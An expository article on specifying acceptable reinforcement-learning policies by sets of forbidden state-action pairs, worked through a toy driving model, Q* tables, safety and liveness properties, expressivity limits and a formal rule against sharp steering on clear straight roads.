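# Defining good policies by sets of state-action pairs in reinforcement learning

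## Policies, rewards and properties of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the program can meet. Researchers usually judge a policy by the reward it collects, but they can also mark certain pairs of situation and action as unacceptable and call a policy good if it never chooses one of them. *Introspection Learning* (Serrano and Warren, 2019) defines good policies this way. For example, a good driving policy makes no unexpected sharp turns while the road ahead is straight and clear.

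### The Markov decision process

Both ways of judging use the same model, the Markov decision process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A simplified version of driving can be described in these terms.

Let the car be in one of three states. In the state *clear*, the road ahead is straight and free of obstacles. In *blocked*, an obstacle lies ahead. In *wrecked*, the journey is over. Every state offers the same three actions: keep straight, brake, turn sharply. Write S for the set of states and A for the set of actions. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the car is next in state s′ if it takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the number it receives for taking a in s. Here the car earns 6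 for keeping straight on a clear road and 0 for everything else. The transition probabilities are these:

| State | Keep straight | Brake | Turn sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear 0.75, blocked 0.25 | clear 1 | clear 0.5, wrecked 0.5 |
| blocked | wrecked 1 | clear 1 | clear 0.75, wrecked 0.25 |
| wrecked | wrecked 1 | wrecked 1 | wrecked 1 |

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The state must therefore include everything that affects what happens next, which depends on the task. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for city driving, whereas a racing car also needs a model of its tyres and suspension. The choice of state also limits what a designer can demand of a policy. If the state does not record obstacles, a rule about single state-action pairs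 cannot distinguish a clear road from a blocked one.

A policy π is deterministic if it assigns one action π(s) to each state s, and stochastic if it assigns each action a a probability π(a | s), with the probabilities adding up to 1 in every state. The rule "keep straight when the road is clear, brake when it is blocked" is a deterministic policy once it also assigns an action to the state where the car is wrecked, though the choice there makes no difference.

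The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that the policy collects:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 6 that arrives three steps from now counts as 6 × 0.8³, or about 3.1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards, called the return, stays finite even for a task that never ends. Because transitions are random, researchers compare policies by their expected return.

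The action value Q of a pair (s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The starred version, Q*, assumes that the best possible policy follows. It satisfies an equation that ties each pair to its successors, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ in s′. Solving it for the toy car with γ = 0.8 gives nine numbers:

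| Q* | Keep straight | Brake | Turn sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| blocked | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| wrecked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top left entry is the value of keeping straight on a clear road, which earns 6 immediately. The road then stays clear with probability 0.75, where the best action is worth 25, or becomes blocked with probability 0.25, where the best action is worth 20. The value is therefore 6 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 20) = 25. The 10 for a sharp turn on a clear road is the value of turning sharply once and driving optimally afterwards. A policy that turns sharply on every clear stretch earns nothing, so the same pair has an action value of 0 under that policy.

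Here, an optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a finite process with γ below 1 always has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Such a policy can be read directly from the table of Q*. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) gives the standard result that a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it picks an optimal action in every state, meaning an action with the highest Q* in that state's row. The toy car has three optimal policies, which all keep straight on a clear road and brake before an obstacle, and differ only in the action they choose for the wreck.

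### Shading the cells of a table

Both tables have a row for each of the three states and a column for each of the three actions. Each of the nine cells is a state-action pair (s, a), and the set of all these pairs is S×A. A deterministic policy has one marked cell in each row, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic policies.

A designer can define good policies by dividing the state-action pairs into a forbidden set and an allowed set. A deterministic policy is good if the action it chooses in each state forms an allowed pair with that state. For the rule against sharp turns, the designer forbids one pair, a sharp turn on a clear road, and 18 of the 27 deterministic policies remain good. A stochastic policy is good if, in every state, it gives forbidden actions zero probability.

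Whether a policy is good does not depend on the rewards. Suppose somebody sets the reward for a sharp turn on a clear road at 20, perhaps because such turns sometimes open a short cut. Turning sharply there becomes optimal, with a value of about 33 compared with about 31 for keeping straight, even though half of the turns wreck the car. The shading does not change, so the newly optimal policy is not good. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an optimiser can exploit a reward function in ways its designer did not intend.

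The two standards also differ on rare faults. Suppose that, under the original rewards, a policy follows the optimal one except that on a clear road it turns sharply one time in a hundred. Its expected return from a clear road drops from 25 to about 24.4. Someone who measures return over a moderate number of test drives could easily miss that drop, but the policy fails outright by the shaded table.

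However, a policy counts as good whenever it avoids the shaded cells, whatever else it does. A policy that always keeps straight makes no sharp turns, so it passes, even though it drives into the first obstacle it meets. To exclude it, the designer has to shade a second cell, for keeping straight when the road is blocked. A policy that always brakes also passes, even though it never gets anywhere.

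A shaded cell is different from an action that the model leaves out. Many decision processes list the admissible actions for each state, and Gammelli and colleagues use these lists for physical limits and logical constraints. In their example of a store that holds at most two items, a full store can order nothing more, and the model contains no such order. In contrast, a car can turn sharply on a clear road, and the model includes what happens then, but the designer claims that a good policy does not make that turn.

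### Properties in place of demonstrations

The definition by state-action pairs comes from work on verifying neural networks. Serrano and Warren, of HRL Laboratories, wanted to know whether there are any situations in which a trained policy would select certain given actions, and they used a set of state-action pairs to make that question precise. AAAI (2019) lists their talk in the programme of its spring symposium on the verification of neural networks.

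*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to a policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as a case where the inverse approach helps. A driver balances several aims, and it may be hard to write down a reward function that trades them off correctly, while an expert can simply show how to drive.

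An expert's behaviour alone does not determine the expert's reward function, because different reward functions can make the same policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) therefore begins by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In the toy example, a car that keeps straight on clear roads and brakes at obstacles is consistent with the rewards above, but also with the same rewards doubled. It is even consistent with a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes all 27 policies optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning methods add a further criterion to choose among the candidates.

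Serrano and Warren call their problem closely related, but they assume knowledge of properties that a target policy should have, rather than a target policy or recordings of one. In the simplest case, such a property is a subset of S×A. They can write it down before any reward exists, using only what they call a "pre-Markov decision process", which consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities without the reward. The test itself compares marks with shading and doesn't use the transition probabilities, but they matter when a designer decides what to shade.

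Inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody who can perform the task, and it yields a reward function, which ranks all policies. A property needs somebody who can name wrong choices in advance, and it sorts policies into two groups without ranking them within either group. It also avoids the trade-offs that make a driving reward hard to write, such as how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid a sharp turn. Naming plainly wrong choices, such as steering off an empty road, looks like the easier job, but it gets harder as the cases become less clear. Serrano and Warren count the design of suitable sets among the main engineering challenges of their method, which also penalises the forbidden pairs during training.

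They leave open what makes a choice wrong. They expect goodness to concern safety and robustness in many cases, and most of their examples do, but they stress that it could concern performance. In one experiment, a simulated moon landing, they searched for states to the side of the landing zone in which the policy would steer the craft still further away. They describe this as an attempt to reduce obviously risky actions, but the simulator also gives negative reward for moving away from the pad, so the same choices are poor performance.

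### Safety and liveness

In program verification, "safety" has a technical sense that is wider than the everyday one. Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977, along with the term "liveness". A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If a run of a program violates a safety property, it does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that every property of a program's runs is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

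For a car, a run is a sequence of state-action pairs. "No pair in the forbidden set ever occurs" is a safety property of such runs because a single forbidden pair violates it, regardless of what follows. The reason for forbidding a pair does not matter. A rule against braking on a clear road would protect only speed, but it would still be a safety property in the technical sense. Serrano and Warren's remark about performance therefore fits the form of their definition.

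The condition on the policy is somewhat stricter than the property of runs, because it covers every row of the table, including states that the car never enters. In the toy model, a car that starts on a clear road and always brakes there never meets an obstacle. If its policy makes a forbidden choice in the *blocked* row, that choice never appears in its runs, but the policy still fails the condition.

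Liveness properties are harder to express in the table. "The car eventually drives along a clear stretch" is a liveness property, and the policy that always brakes violates it, although no single act of braking does. A designer can shade the cell for braking on a clear road, but this also rules out a driver who brakes there once and then moves on. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. "The car drives along a clear stretch within ten steps" is violated at a definite moment, the tenth step without progress. To express this with single state-action pairs, the designer has to add a step counter to the state, and can then shade braking on a clear road when the time has run out.

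Serrano and Warren mention a more general version, in which a property is a set of finite sequences of state-action pairs. A ban on two sharp turns in a row would then need no extra memory in the state. They restrict their paper to single pairs.

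## How a set of state-action pairs separates good policies from bad ones

Let U be the allowed set, a subset of S×A, and let U(s) be the set of allowed actions in state s, meaning the actions a for which (s, a) lies in U. A deterministic policy π is good if

(s, π(s)) ∈ U for every state s.

The forbidden set B contains all the remaining pairs, which gives an equivalent condition:

π(s) ≠ a for every pair (s, a) in B.

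A policy forms exactly one state-action pair in each state, and that pair is in either U or B, so both lines define the same set of policies.

In the main text of their paper, Serrano and Warren leave the words "for every state" implicit. The appendix is explicit. There they start from a non-empty set of good policies and make what they call the Bad Set assumption: some set B of pairs exists such that a policy is good exactly when π(s) ≠ a for all (s, a) in B. (Their letter U has a different meaning from the one here. It denotes the pairs that a search procedure looks for, which are usually the bad ones.)

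The Bad Set assumption is a restriction, because some sets of policies have no such B. If B exists, it is unique. For any pair outside B, a policy can choose that pair and an allowed action in every other state, so at least one good policy uses it. B therefore consists of exactly the pairs that no good policy chooses.

Serrano and Warren define a policy as a probability distribution over actions in each state, but the condition π(s) ≠ a presumes a deterministic one. Taken literally, it would let through a policy that turns sharply on a clear road with probability 0.99, since a distribution of that sort is not equal to the action "turn sharply". For stochastic policies the condition has to refer to the probabilities:

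if π(a | s) > 0, then a ∈ U(s).

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this condition to describe which sets of policies a reward can make optimal.

Under this condition, random exploration can make a policy bad. During training, Serrano and Warren's agents followed an ε-greedy policy, which usually takes the action that the network rates highest but takes a random action with a small probability ε. This gives every action a positive probability in every state, so the policy is bad if B contains even one pair. The corresponding greedy policy, which always takes the highest-rated action, may still be good.

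### Counting good policies and combining rules

A good policy exists exactly when every U(s) contains at least one action. If every state has an allowed action, choosing one for each state gives a good policy. If some state has none, every policy is bad, because a policy must choose an action in every state. One fully shaded row therefore makes every policy bad, even if the car never enters that state.

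This matters to a designer who wants to keep the toy car from being wrecked. Shading the whole *wrecked* row looks natural, but it forbids everything the car might do after the crash and leaves no good policy at all. The designer has to shade the pairs that can lead to the wreck. There are three of them:

| State | Keep straight | Brake | Turn sharply | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | allowed | allowed | forbidden | 2 |
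| blocked | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | 1 |
| wrecked | allowed | allowed | allowed | 3 |

With finitely many states, the number of good deterministic policies is the product of the sizes of the sets U(s). Here, 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 of the 27 deterministic policies are good. Three of the six are the optimal policies, and the other three brake both on clear roads and before obstacles. Shading only the last step before the harm works in this model because braking always gets the car out of the *blocked* state, but other models have states with no safe way out.

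The share of policies that are good shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. If each of 100 states has three actions, one of them forbidden, the share is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 in a billion billion, so a policy drawn at random is almost certainly bad. But there are still about 10³⁰ good policies, and it is easy to write one down because the action for each state can be chosen independently.

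Other work on decision processes also maps states to sets of actions, usually defining the sets to be non-empty. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) assigns each state a non-empty set of actions from which a user may choose. The intended users include doctors, who are reluctant to follow a system that prescribes a single treatment when several are about equally good. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) uses "multi-strategies", which also never offer an empty set, to build a controller that can adapt if an action becomes unavailable while the system is running. In both papers an algorithm computes the sets to meet a target, such as near-optimal return or a limit on expected cost. In Serrano and Warren's definition the designer supplies the set of state-action pairs, so somebody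 has to check that every state has at least one action.

Empty rows also cause trouble if a designer deletes all forbidden actions from the model and runs a learning algorithm on what is left. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines a Markov decision process as having at least one available action in every state, so the reduced model is a Markov decision process only if no row is empty. In that case, its policies are exactly the good policies of the original model.

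Combining several rules often produces empty rows. If two rules have allowed sets U₁ and U₂, a policy obeys both exactly when all its pairs lie in U₁ ∩ U₂. The combined forbidden set is the union of the two forbidden sets. The table above combines three rules that each forbid one cell. Any one rule alone leaves 18 good policies, and all three together leave 6.

Suppose a colleague adds a rule against braking before an obstacle, because a lorry may be following close behind. On its own, this rule also leaves 18 good policies. But it shades the last open cell of the *blocked* row in the table, so no good policy remains. Checking the rules two at a time would not reveal the conflict, because any two of the rules against keeping straight, braking and turning sharply before an obstacle leave one action, while all three together leave none. The designer has to apply all the rules together and check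 that every row still has an open cell.

The designer could split the *blocked* state in two, one with a lorry behind and one without, and apply the new rule only in the first. The rules would then conflict in fewer situations, but every action would still be forbidden with a lorry behind and an obstacle ahead. A set of pairs doesn't rank the rules, so somebody has to decide which rule to relax, and then unshade a cell.

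### Choices in different states

Intersection lets a designer require that a policy obey both of two rules, but not that it obey at least one of them. Suppose a road has two stretches, s₁ and s₂, and the car can keep left or right on each. The four deterministic policies, with the choice on s₁ first, are left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The designer wants the car to use the same side on both stretches but does not mind which side, so left-left and right-right should be good and the other two bad.

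No set of allowed state-action pairs admits exactly the policies that take the same action in both states. To admit left-left, the set must contain (s₁, left) and (s₂, left). To admit right-right, it must contain (s₁, right) and (s₂, right). The set then contains all four possible pairs, so it also admits left-right and right-left. The designer could exclude left-right only by forbidding (s₁, left), which also excludes left-left, or (s₂, right), which also excludes right-right.

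*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) reverses this example. Its good policies are the two that take a different action in each of two states, and any allowed set that admits both also admits the two policies that repeat an action. The paper also describes a grid world in which the agent should always move in the same direction. Only four policies do so, but every direction occurs in every cell under one of them, so the smallest allowed set that admits all four contains every state-action pair. On a grid of nine cells, that set admits 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. The paper uses both examples to study what rewards can express, and rewards have the same limitation.

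With finitely many states, a set of deterministic policies comes from an allowed set of state-action pairs exactly when it contains every mixture of its members, where a mixture of two policies copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest. To test whether an allowed set can separate the desired policies from the unwanted ones, one can take U to be all the pairs that the desired policies use and check whether any unwanted policy uses only pairs in U. If one does, no allowed set can separate them, because any set that admits all the desired policies must contain these pairs and so also admits the unwanted policy.

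Except in the smallest problems, most sets of policies do not come from an allowed set of state-action pairs. Abel and colleagues call any non-empty set of deterministic policies a "set of acceptable policies". With two states and two actions, 9 of the 15 such sets come from an allowed set. For the toy car, 343 of about 134 million do. Nobody would want most of those 134 million, but the sets that are ruled out include some ordinary requirements. "Turn sharply in at most one state" is ruled out because a policy that turns sharply only on clear roads and one that does so only before obstacles both satisfy it, but they have a mixture that turns sharply in both states. "Break this rule somewhere" is usually ruled out too, so even when the good policies come from an allowed set, the bad ones generally don't.

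Anyone who allows several actions per state therefore has to accept every combination of them. Milani Fard and Pineau value a set of suggestions by the return a user would get by picking the worst suggested action in every state. Dräger and colleagues call a multi-strategy sound for a requirement only if every strategy that complies with the multi-strategy meets the requirement. In their example, a robot must reach its destination in at most 5 expected moves. Their multi-strategy lets the robot set off either south or east but allows only one direction at each of two later locations. The southern route takes 3.5 moves on average and the eastern route 5, so both permitted strategies meet the requirement.

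A set of allowed state-action pairs also cannot require a policy to randomise. If a stochastic policy is good, so is every deterministic policy that picks one of its positive-probability actions in each state. Skalse and Abate give playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability as an example of a task that needs randomness. An allowed set that admits this policy must contain all three moves, so it also admits a policy that always plays rock.

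Dräger and colleagues describe a more general object, the randomised multi-strategy, which does constrain probabilities. It draws a set of allowed actions at random, and the controller then chooses from that set. In one of their examples, the set contains both east and south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3 and only east with probability 0.2. The controller therefore goes east with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, depending on how it chooses when both directions are allowed. This rules out a controller that goes east with probability 0.8, which a plain allowed set containing both directions would accept.

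### Every state or only the visited ones

A weaker definition would require a policy to choose allowed actions only in the states it can reach from a given start. The definition above implies this one, but not the reverse, since a policy that meets the weaker definition could still choose disallowed actions in states it cannot reach.

Abel and colleagues give a small example that shows the difference between checking a policy on visited states and checking it on all states. The process has two states and two actions, starts in the first state, and never reaches the second. Suppose the designer wants action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second, and forbids the other two pairs. A policy that takes action 2 in both states passes the check on visited states but fails the check on all states, because its only forbidden choice is in the second state. Under any reward, this policy and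 the desired one collect the same return from the start state, so that return can't be used to distinguish them.

In the toy model with the three forbidden pairs above and a start on a clear road, the weaker definition admits 12 policies, while the original admits 6. A car that keeps straight on clear roads will eventually meet an obstacle, where it has to brake. This leaves 3 policies, which differ only in the action they choose in the wreck state. A car that brakes on clear roads stays where it is, so it can have any action in the other two states, which adds 9 policies.

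No set of allowed pairs yields exactly these 12 policies under the original definition, because some mixtures of them are not among the 12. One of the policies keeps straight on clear roads and brakes before obstacles. Another brakes on clear roads but would keep straight before an obstacle if it ever met one. A mixture that takes its clear-road action from the first and its obstacle action from the second keeps straight in both states and hits the first obstacle. Under the weaker definition, the choice in one row decides whether another row counts, so one cannot judge each row separately. The verdict also depends on the start state and on which transitions have positive probability, neither of which the original test needs.

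The better definition depends on how far the designer trusts the model. If somebody sets the car down in front of an obstacle, a policy judged only on visited states may drive straight into it. The same can happen if the model wrongly rules out a transition. Judging every state guards against both problems, but it also rejects policies for faults that will never matter. With continuous states, many combinations of position and speed may never occur.

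Serrano and Warren search a whole region of states for forbidden choices, and they note that the policy may be unable to reach the states the search finds. In their moon-landing experiment, the solver proved more regions free of forbidden choices early in training than at the end. They suspect that the networks had forgotten some of what they had learned. The agents were typically very good at landing by the end of training, so Serrano and Warren think the lapses were probably in states the policy could no longer reach. If so, a policy can do worse on this stricter test even as its performance improves.

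Some policies have no choices to judge outside the reachable states. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) describes policies as usually partial, meaning that they assign no actions to some combinations of values, such as those that represent unreachable states. For a partial policy, "every state" can only mean every state in which the policy has a choice, unless somebody fills in the gaps. A neural network produces an output for any input of the right size, including impossible ones. For a network, the designer can take a middle course by leaving the rows of impossible states unshaded, which allows every choice there but still tests possible states that the policy happens to avoid.

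### Sequences of pairs

Serrano and Warren describe their more general properties, the sets of finite sequences, in a footnote. Each set must be non-empty, and its sequences must fit the transition probabilities, meaning that each state after the first can follow from the pair before it. In the toy model, keeping straight on a clear road and then braking before an obstacle is a sequence that fits, but braking on a clear road and then braking before an obstacle is not, because braking on a clear road never leads to the *blocked* state.

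The footnote does not define when a policy has such a property. The natural reading is that a policy is good if it can never produce a sequence outside the set. Single pairs are then the special case of sequences of length one.

By forbidding sequences of pairs, a designer can make the action allowed in one state depend on the action taken in another, which a set of single pairs can't do. In the example with two stretches of road, if the car drives from s₁ to s₂, the designer can forbid (s₁, left) followed by (s₂, right), and (s₁, right) followed by (s₂, left). The left-right and right-left policies are then bad, while left-left and right-right are still allowed. If there are other stretches between s₁ and s₂, the designer has to forbid every longer sequence that starts with one choice at s₁ and ends with the opposite choice at s₂.

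The benefit of a rule about order or repetition depends on whether the policy has a memory. In the toy model, suppose the designer bans two sharp turns in a row and the policy sees only the current state. A policy that turns sharply on a clear road has a 50 per cent chance of being on a clear road again at the next step, where it turns sharply again. A policy that turns sharply in the wreck does so for ever. A policy that turns sharply only before obstacles never makes two sharp turns in a row. The ban therefore excludes the same policies as forbidding sharp turns in two states, the clear road and the wreck. It adds something new only for policies that remember their last action, because such a policy can turn sharply once on a clear road and then keep straight.

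The list also grows as the sequences get longer. The toy model has 9 single pairs, 36 possible sequences of two pairs and 141 of three. So a designer would have to describe the set by a formula or a small program, and a checker would have to follow the policy through several steps. Serrano and Warren mention analyzing whole trajectories as future work.

Even sequences of state-action pairs cannot express some requirements. Suppose the road forks, with s₁ on one branch and s₂ on the other, so that no journey includes both. Each journey of the left-right policy then looks like a journey of left-left or of right-right, and finding the inconsistency requires comparing two journeys. Computer scientists call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties, a term that Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined in 2008. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes robustness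 among the concepts that need such comparisons. For example, a requirement that a driving policy react alike to two nearly identical views of the road concerns two states that may never occur in the same journey.

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) applies hyperproperties to reinforcement learning by training policies on requirements that relate several runs. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move across a grid of nine cells, three of which are on fire. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic must not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put the fire out. Formally, for every path of the firefighter there must be a path of the medic that meets these conditions. *HypRL* turns this requirement into a score for how well a group of runs satisfies it, and uses that score as the reward. It seeks the policies most likely to satisfy the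 requirement, which is a weaker goal than ruling out every violation.

A set of state-action pairs could express both constraints if a single controller moved both agents and its state recorded both positions and all the fires. The designer would forbid any joint move that takes the agents too far apart or sends the medic into a burning cell. The table would need a row for each combination of two positions and three fires, or 9 × 9 × 2³ = 648 rows.

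## Writing the rule against sharp turns on a clear straight road

The toy car has nine state-action pairs, so a designer can shade the forbidden ones by hand. A real car's speed and steering angle vary continuously, so the designer has to describe the forbidden set with a formula. For Serrano and Warren's driving example, the formula must define "straight", "clear" and "sharp" numerically.

### Variables and thresholds

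The state has to show whether the road is straight and clear, so it includes the curvature κ of the road ahead, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend in metres, and the clear distance d ahead in metres. The action is the steering angle δ of the front wheels, with δ = 0 for straight ahead. The designer might call a road straight if its radius is at least 1,000 m (|κ| ≤ 0.001) and clear if d ≥ 100.

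For "sharp", the obvious first attempt is a fixed angle, such as anything above 2°. But the effect of a steering angle depends on speed. In a simple model of a car whose tyres do not slip, the sideways acceleration is

v² tan δ / L,

where v is the speed in metres per second and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. With a wheelbase of 2.8 m, an angle of 2° produces about 0.3 m/s² at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and 7.8 m/s² at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Passengers would hardly notice the turn at the lower speed, while the same angle at the higher speed comes close to the limit of what ordinary tyres can hold on a dry road. No other fixed angle solves the problem. A limit strict enough for the motorway would stop a car from pulling out from the kerb on an empty street, and a limit that permits pulling out would also permit a violent swerve at 90 km/h.

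The designer can limit the sideways acceleration instead. A limit of 2 m/s² allows every angle with |tan δ| ≤ 2L/v² = 5.6/v², which shrinks quickly as the car speeds up:

| Speed (m/s) | Sideways acceleration at 2° (m/s²) | Largest allowed angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 12.6° |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.2° |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.4° |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.80° |
| 25 | 7.8 | 0.51° |

Speed therefore has to be part of the state, which becomes s = (κ, d, v). The forbidden set is

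B = {(κ, d, v, δ) : |κ| ≤ 0.001 and d ≥ 100 and v² |tan δ| > 5.6}.

On a bend or behind an obstacle, U(s) contains every steering angle. On a clear straight road, it contains only the angles up to the limit in the table. An angle of 0 is in U(s) for every state, so good policies exist.

The thresholds also affect one another. To follow a bend of curvature κ at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²|κ|. On the sharpest bend that still counts as straight, this is about 0.6 m/s² at 25 m/s and reaches the limit of 2 m/s² at about 45 m/s (160 km/h). If the designer had counted roads as straight down to a radius of 250 m, a car at 25 m/s would need 2.5 m/s² to follow the sharpest of them, so the rule would forbid it to stay on the road. A more careful formula would limit only the difference between the car's sideways acceleration and the acceleration the road requires.

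### Which sets the definition admits

Serrano and Warren require the subset of S×A to be definable in the first-order theory of real arithmetic with common non-linear functions, such as sine, logarithm, maximum and hyperbolic tangent. Such a definition is a finite formula that builds on comparisons of real-valued expressions using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The driving rule meets this requirement. Its last condition uses the tangent, which is the sine divided by the cosine, so for angles below 90° the condition is equivalent to v² |sin δ| > 5.6 cos δ.

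Their experiments used a narrower class, the semialgebraic sets, which are finite unions of sets defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The driving rule is not semialgebraic as written, because the tangent is not a polynomial, but it becomes semialgebraic if the designer uses t = tan δ as the action instead of δ. The forbidden set then has one piece for left turns and one for right turns. With left as positive, the left-turn piece consists of the points with −0.001 ≤ κ ≤ 0.001, d ≥ 100 and v² t > 5.6.

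The rule gets even simpler if the policy chooses from a short list of steering angles. The tangent of each angle is then a constant, so the last condition reduces to a minimum speed. An angle of 0.5° is sharp above 25.3 m/s, 2° above 12.7 m/s and 10° above 5.6 m/s. For each angle, the states in which the rule forbids it form a box. Serrano and Warren searched sets of this shape in their moon-landing experiment, where the craft has four possible actions. They defined the states to the side of the landing zone as those with a horizontal position below −0.25 or above 0.25, and divided this region into smaller boxes.

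The restriction matters because a solver tests a policy by searching for a state s where the pair (s, π(s)) is forbidden. A small neural network is itself a long formula made of sums, products and functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The solver can combine this formula with the rule only if both are written in a language it can process. Alfred Tarski showed that a procedure can always decide whether purely polynomial formulas have a solution. This is no longer true when the sine function is added. The equation sin(πx) = 0, where π is the number and not the policy, holds exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sines can express equations over the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those.

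Serrano and Warren used dReal, a solver that handles such functions by allowing a one-sided error. If it reports that no solution exists, the result is reliable, but a solution it reports may be spurious, which one can check by running the network on the reported state.

Thresholds of this sort are common in robotics. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements have the form μ(s) ≥ c, where μ is a real-valued function of the state and c is a threshold. "Clear" has this form with μ(s) = d and c = 100, and "straight" has it with μ(s) = −|κ| and c = −0.001. The logic also gives a number for how much a signal satisfies or violates each formula. A plain set has no such measure, so a turn at 2.1 m/s² and a turn at 7.8 m/s² are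 equally forbidden.

### The word "unexpected"

Serrano and Warren wrote that a good driving policy would not make "unexpected sharp turns", but nothing in the formula corresponds to "unexpected". Suppose a car moves sideways by W metres in T seconds, and its sideways acceleration follows one full sine wave, first towards the new position and then away from it. The peak acceleration is 2πW/T². A lane change of 3.5 m peaks at 1.4 m/s² if it takes four seconds and at 2.4 m/s² if it takes three. Moving over by 1 m in 1.5 seconds to miss a pothole peaks at 2.8 m/s². The three-second lane change and the pothole swerve both break the rule, although a careful driver might do either.

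If d measures the distance to anything the car should not drive over, a road with a pothole 30 m ahead is not clear, and the rule does not apply. Lane changes are harder to handle because the car usually makes them to follow its route, not to avoid something on the road. The designer can add a variable m to the state, equal to 1 during a planned lane change and 0 otherwise, and apply the limit of 2 m/s² only when m = 0. A higher limit, perhaps 4 m/s², could apply when m = 1, so that turns during a lane change are still limited.

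The rule's effect then depends on what sets m. If a separate route planner sets it, the rule tests whether the steering fits the plan, but a plan full of pointless lane changes still passes. If the policy under test sets m itself, it can avoid the stricter limit by setting m to indicate a lane change whenever it turns.

"Unexpected" could also mean unexpected to other drivers. The state would then record how long the indicator has been on, and the designer might allow a brisk turn after three seconds of signalling. This is a different rule, because a driver who swerves away from a lorry drifting in from the next lane has a good reason but has given no signal. The variables κ, d and v do not record the lorry either, because d measures only the distance ahead.

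### Forbidding too much or too little

A rule that forbids too much produces false alarms, which are states where the policy chose a forbidden action but a person can judge the choice harmless. The designer can also run the rule over recordings of good driving, where every violation comes from either a lapse by the driver or a fault in the rule. Another sign that the rule forbids too much is that a planner that must obey it has no permitted action. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) gives the example of a fixed gap that a car must keep when it passes a parked vehicle. The gap works on most roads, but on a narrow one it can leave the planner without a path.

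Gaps in a rule are harder to notice, because a policy that exploits them passes the test. The 100 m threshold leaves such a gap. If a driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 5 m/s stops in 7.5 m. With an obstacle 60 m ahead, the road is clear for any practical purpose, but the rule does not apply, so the policy may turn the wheel fully. At 25 m/s the stopping distance is about 88 m, so 100 m is a sensible threshold only for fast roads. The designer could instead use d ≥ v + v²/10, which is still a polynomial condition. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving, also derives its distances from reaction times and braking.

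The rule also allows weaving. A car that alternates between steering left at 1.9 m/s² and right at 1.9 m/s² never makes a forbidden choice, however long it continues. To forbid this, the designer has to add the previous steering angle to the state and limit how much the angle changes from one step to the next. The designer can find such gaps by watching what policies that satisfy the rule do in simulation, or by inventing examples of bad driving and checking whether the rule forbids them.

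### Rules over camera images

The formula for B requires values for κ and d, but many driving networks receive a camera image instead, so their state is a long list of pixel values. A clear straight road may be wet or dry, sunlit or in shadow. Dusk changes almost every pixel in the image of a clear road, while a distant pedestrian who blocks the road changes only a few dozen. No manageable list of inequalities over pixel values separates clear roads from blocked ones. Serrano and Warren also name state spaces built from video as a scaling problem for their solver.

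Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) met this difficulty on a small scale in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*. They took 385 photographs of a Lego track from a robot car and trained a network to find the centre of the track in greyscale images of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 numbers each. They required only that small changes to a given photograph leave the answer roughly the same. Even this was hard to prove. When they allowed each normalised pixel value to change by 0.001, the one tool that returned usable output could only narrow the horizontal coordinate of the centre to between 9 and 107, almost the full width of the image. They concluded that people can specify regions of input only for simple, low-dimensional problems, and that checks around existing images give no real guarantee for unseen ones.

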